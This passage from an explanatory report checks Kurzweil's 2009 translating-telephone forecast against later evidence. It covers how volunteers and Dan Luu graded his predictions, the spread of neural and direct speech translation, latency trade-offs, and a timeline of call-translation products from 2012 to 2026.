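The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and they could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was more negative, rating 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false. Unlike the first group, its members could choose which statements to grade, and Armstrong did not tell them to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. Either difference may have affected the result.

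Luu objects that adding up assessments makes little sense when some volunteers graded far more statements than others. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the 531 assessments. But the random order reduces this problem, and Armstrong found that the result barely changed when he gave each volunteer equal weight. The totals therefore seem to be a fair summary of what these nine people thought of the list. They are much less informative about individual forecasts, since each statement received only about three assessments on average. Armstrong's posts report the totals but no score for the translating telephone. His later survey of the forecasts for 2019 doesn't provide one either, because those forecasts have a different date and wording.

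Luu's 7% comes from a different list, a Wikipedia page of forecasts from several of Kurzweil's books. It doesn't include the 2009 forecast about translating telephones, but it has two related ones. The first is that translating telephones would let people speak to each other in different languages by the "early 2000s". Luu graded this "No", commenting that the technology "was basically hopeless in 2010". This is the closest Luu comes to grading the 2009 forecast. The comment is too harsh, since the military systems of 2007 already conveyed most of the important words.

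The other is the forecast for 2019, that translating machines would be much better and routinely used in conversations. Luu graded it "Yes", but only because it was "basically meaningless" to predict that translation would improve over 20 years. Elsewhere on the list, Luu failed forecasts when only one of their parts came true, but he graded this one entirely on quality and didn't check whether people routinely used the machines.

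## How live speech translation arrived after 2009

The Japanese mobile operator NTT DOCOMO launched something close to Kurzweil's translating telephone on 1 November 2012, almost three years after his deadline. The service translated conversations between Japanese and English, Chinese or Korean, and gave the translation as speech and on-screen text, according to NTT DOCOMO (2012). Kurzweil's example had used English and Japanese. Subscribers with an Android phone or tablet could get the app for free and use it to call landlines as well. The translation came after a delay of several seconds, according to Inquirer Technology's *Japan firm launches real-time telephone translation* (2012).

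About 1,000 subscribers had tried an earlier version between November 2011 and March 2012, and about 70% of them said they would like to use it again, according to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO to Conduct Second Trial of Cloud-based Translator Phone Service* (2012). That suggests demand, although people who join a trial are probably keener than most. Kurzweil argues that a slightly late forecast still counts, but the service was still in its first trial when a two-year grace period would have ended in December 2011.

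The 2012 service also covered only three language pairs, all involving Japanese. It took more than another decade for the leading smartphones to have built-in call translation, and during that time researchers replaced the method of translation.

### Neural machine translation

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, trained on whole sentence pairs, to translate sentences from one language into another. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google built to replace its statistical system. The new system consists of an encoder, an attention module and a decoder.

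Consider "Ich nehme Ihren Vorschlag an" ("I accept your proposal"). *Nehme* and *an* are two halves of one verb, which is the kind of split that gave statistical systems trouble. The encoder reads the German and represents each word as a list of numbers. Its first layer reads the sentence in both directions, so the numbers for *nehme* can reflect the *an* that comes later. (The system actually works with pieces of words, which helps it with rare ones.)

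Before the decoder writes each English word, the attention module gives every German word a score *s* for its relevance to the next step. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word *t* = exp(*s*ₜ) / the sum of exp(*s*) over all the words.

Suppose the decoder has written "I", and the scores are 3 for *nehme* and *an*, 1 for *Vorschlag* and 0 for the other two words. These invented scores give weights of about 45% each for *nehme* and *an*, 6% for *Vorschlag* and 2% for each of the others. The module uses these weights to average the encoder's numbers, so the decoder receives mostly information about the two halves of the verb. The formula doesn't limit how far apart the two halves can be, as the word groups in Verbmobil's statistical method did.

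The decoder combines this average with the words it has already produced and calculates a probability for every possible next word. Here "accept" should get a much higher probability than "take". The decoder adds the word and repeats the process until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

Google tested the system on 500 sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages rated each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

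| Direction | Statistical system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

Wu and colleagues say the neural system reduced translation errors by about 60%. But the raters scored translations rather than counting errors, so that figure is the share of the gap between the statistical system and human translators that the neural system closed. That is still a large improvement for a single change of method. The test used isolated written sentences, so it does not show how well the system would have handled a phone call.

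The new method partly supports Kurzweil's reasoning about hardware. Training a basic English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and Wu and colleagues note that the cost of computing had kept neural translation out of many practical services. Cheaper computing therefore made a better method affordable as well as speeding up the old one. But researchers still had to invent the method and find the data. The public English–French collection held 36 million sentence pairs, about 600 times as many as Verbmobil's statistical system was trained on, and Google's own collections were at least 100 times larger than that.

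### One model for many languages

Seventy languages form 2,415 possible pairs, and most pairs have few translated texts to learn from, so building a separate system for each would be impractical. Developers can train a single multilingual model on examples from many pairs, labeling each example with the desired output language. Because the languages share one network, Spanish examples can improve Portuguese translation. The model can also learn to interpret Japanese input from Japanese–English examples and to produce Spanish from English–Spanish examples. It can then often translate Japanese into Spanish without going through English.

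Speech translation in Google Meet, the company's video-meeting service, used to cover five languages and worked only to and from English. In June 2026 Google introduced a single speech model that handles more than 70 languages and, in Meet, more than 2,000 combinations of them, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. The combinations don't necessarily work equally well, because a shared model reduces the shortage of data for smaller languages but does not remove it.

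### Direct speech translation

Neural translation at first improved only the middle step of the cascade. Recognition errors still passed into the translation, and converting speech to text still removed the speaker's tone and rhythm. Direct speech translation is meant to avoid both problems by training one model to translate speech into speech.

*Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model* (Jia, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presented Translatotron, a model that translates speech directly into speech. It worked, but not as well as a cascade of separate models. One reason is that developers can train each part of a cascade on its own data, and recordings with transcripts are much easier to find than recordings with spoken translations.

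The model also had to match two very long sequences of sound. *Translatotron 2* (2021) addressed this by having one part of the network predict the speech sounds of the translation before another part produced the audio. Developers trained all the parts together, so the new model was not a cascade, but it did better partly because it brought back an intermediate step.

Hibiki, a French-to-English model from 2025, goes further in this direction. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a little more French and either predicts the next piece of English text and the matching sound or waits. It doesn't need a finished transcript before it starts to speak.

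### Why a live translator has to wait

It is hard to choose how long a model should wait before it starts speaking its translation of someone who is still talking. In German, for example, "I signed the contract at the office yesterday" is "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern im Büro unterschrieben", literally "I have the contract yesterday in the office signed". English needs the verb almost at once, but the German speaker says it last. Until then the sentence could still end in *vergessen*, which would make it "I left the contract at the office yesterday".

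The system can wait for the verb, leaving the listener in silence for perhaps two seconds, or it can guess. "Signed" is a good guess after "contract". If such guesses were right 80% of the time, the system would save about 20 seconds of waiting over ten sentences like this one but get two verbs wrong. It can correct a wrong guess in captions when the verb arrives, but a listener has already heard a spoken mistake. Japanese, the language in Kurzweil's example, poses the same problem.

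In *DIAL-S2ST*, Choi, Ahn and Chung (2026) measured this trade-off by adapting Hibiki to make its delay adjustable. They gave one copy of the model up to two seconds of future audio and trained a second copy to produce the same words without it. When the two copies' outputs differed strongly, they left the example out of the text training, because the first copy had probably relied on words that the second had not yet received. This would often happen with a German verb at the end of a sentence.

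| Average delay | Translation score |
|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | 32.5 |
| 2.3 seconds | 34.8 |
| 2.8 seconds | 35.6 |

A speech recogniser transcribes the English output, and a program scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. A good translation in different words loses points, so the score is not a percentage of correct sentences. The first extra half-second of listening raised the score by 2.3 points and the next by only 0.8, so waiting longer soon brings little improvement, at least for French and English, whose word order is similar. Choi and colleagues tested mostly single sentences and did not use human judges. Real calls, with their hesitations and interruptions, are probably harder to translate.

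Other recent systems have delays in the same range. *SimulU* (2026), which translates long stretches of speech in several languages, including German and French, finished one to two seconds after the speaker stopped. *All In Good Time* (Hussein, Albasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses when to speak based on what it has heard. For Spanish, German and French, this cut the delay by up to 26% compared with a fixed rule and slightly improved the translations. For English and Chinese, *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) reports better speech quality than a commercial system, LiveInterpret 2.0, at similar delays, and a study with human listeners supported this result.

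These delays are far shorter than Verbmobil's in 1997, but a system with a short average delay can still have problems that a caller would notice. *NaturalFlow* (2026) criticizes researchers for focusing on quality and delay while treating pauses as a side effect. A system that scores well on both may therefore still sound halting.

### Translation on phone calls

Most early consumer products were not for phone calls. In January 2011, Google added a conversation mode to its Translate app for Android that let two people in the same place talk to each other, first in English and Spanish. It extended the mode to 14 languages that October. Microsoft's Skype Translator, which opened as a preview in December 2014, did translate calls, but it began with English and Spanish and ran on computers. Samsung brought call translation to a mainstream smartphone in January 2024, when the Galaxy S24 came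 out with support for 13 languages.

Apple and Google followed in 2025. On 15 September Apple (2025) released Live Translation as a free update for iPhones that support its AI features. The iPhone speaks the translation aloud during one-to-one phone calls, while FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, shows translated captions. Google's Pixel 10 translates calls between English and ten other languages, and the other person doesn't need a Pixel, according to Android Central's *How to use Voice Translate during phone calls on the Pixel 10*. The Pixel 10 also imitates both speakers' voices, as some of the publicity around Kurzweil's book had promised.

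In November 2026 the French operator Free Mobile removed the need for a particular phone. Its service runs in the mobile network, covers ten languages, and works on calls to landlines and other operators' customers (Telecompaper, *Iliad's Free Mobile offers premium subs network-based call translation in real time*). Both callers hear the translation (MATR, *French telecoms operator Free Mobile now allows you to live translate*, 2026). Vodafone and Ericsson had completed a similar trial on standard voice calls in five European languages by September (Daws, *Vodafone tests live network AI translation with Ericsson*, 2026).

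| Launch | Service | Languages for phone calls | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | NTT DOCOMO | Japanese with three others | An Android device and a DOCOMO subscription |
| January 2024 | Samsung | 13 | A Galaxy S24 |
| 2025 | Google | English with ten others | A Pixel 10 or later |
| September 2025 | Apple | Five at launch, with Chinese, Italian, Japanese and Korean planned by the end of the year | An iPhone that supports Apple's AI features |
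| November 2026 | Free Mobile | Ten | A premium plan |

Face-to-face translation covers many more languages. Google's Translate app offers live translation through headphones in more than 70. On Android, users can also hold the phone to their ear "just like a regular call", but the feature translates someone speaking nearby, such as a tour guide. It is much closer to Kurzweil's listening machine than to his translating telephone. Google's newest model, released on 2 December 2026, is available in Translate and Meet. It cuts the wait before the translation starts from over three seconds to under two, according to company figures in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026).

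Video meetings are somewhere in between, since the speakers are in different places but don't use the phone network. Zoom launched voice translation for English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish in July 2026 (Cabral, 2026, *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026*). Arabic was missing from that list, as it was from Apple's 2025 list for phone calls and the Pixel 10's, although Sakhr had an English–Arabic app in 2009.

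There is little independent evidence of translation quality on real calls. Android Central found that the Pixel 10's translations worked "fairly well" and that the mistakes did not spoil the conversation. A native Hindi speaker who tested English–Hindi calls for Android Authority was less satisfied and described "a mix of awe, amusement, and a few headaches". These individual impressions are a useful check on the companies' own descriptions, but they don't provide an error rate to compare with the US military's results from 2007.

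### How many people use it

The translation figures that companies publish mostly cover uses other than phone calls. *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) reports that people translate around a trillion words a month across Google Translate, Search and text in images. This is good evidence that machine translation in general is in common use, but it gives almost no information about phone calls.

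According to Google's June 2026 announcement, users of Grab, a ride-hailing company, make more than 10 million voice calls a month through its app. Grab was testing Google's model for conversations between drivers and travelers, but the 10 million figure includes all calls, not just translated ones, and many of them are presumably between people who share a language.

No company or survey is known to have published a figure for translated phone calls. The closest evidence comes from NTT DOCOMO's first trial, which measured whether people wanted to use the service again, not how often they used it. Some groups, such as families spread across two countries, may well translate their calls routinely now. But many people who need to call across a language barrier could still ask a bilingual relative, hire an interpreter or send a translated text message, and without data it is impossible to tell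 how often they use call translation instead.

### When each claim came true

| Claim | Date met for phone calls | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way speech translation over a phone | November 2012 | Few; NTT DOCOMO's service fits the description |
| Many language pairs | 2024 or 2025, possibly earlier | How many pairs count as "many", and whether Skype on a computer qualifies |
| Routine on a personal device that is also a phone | 2012 for some users in Japan, 2024 to 2025 more widely | Whether one operator's app is enough |
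| Common use | Not established by December 2026 | No usage figures for calls |

The date for many language pairs is the most open to interpretation. If Samsung's 13 languages work in any combination, they make 78 pairs, which is clearly many. Skype had added several languages by the late 2010s, so a grader who accepts calls made on a computer could choose an earlier date.

Kurzweil's forecast does much better if face-to-face apps count. Google's conversation mode, which ran on ordinary Android phones, reached 14 languages in October 2011, less than two years after the deadline. Counting such apps, three of the four claims came true within a two-year grace period. The fourth was common use, and even Kurzweil did not claim that had happened when he was asked in 2011.
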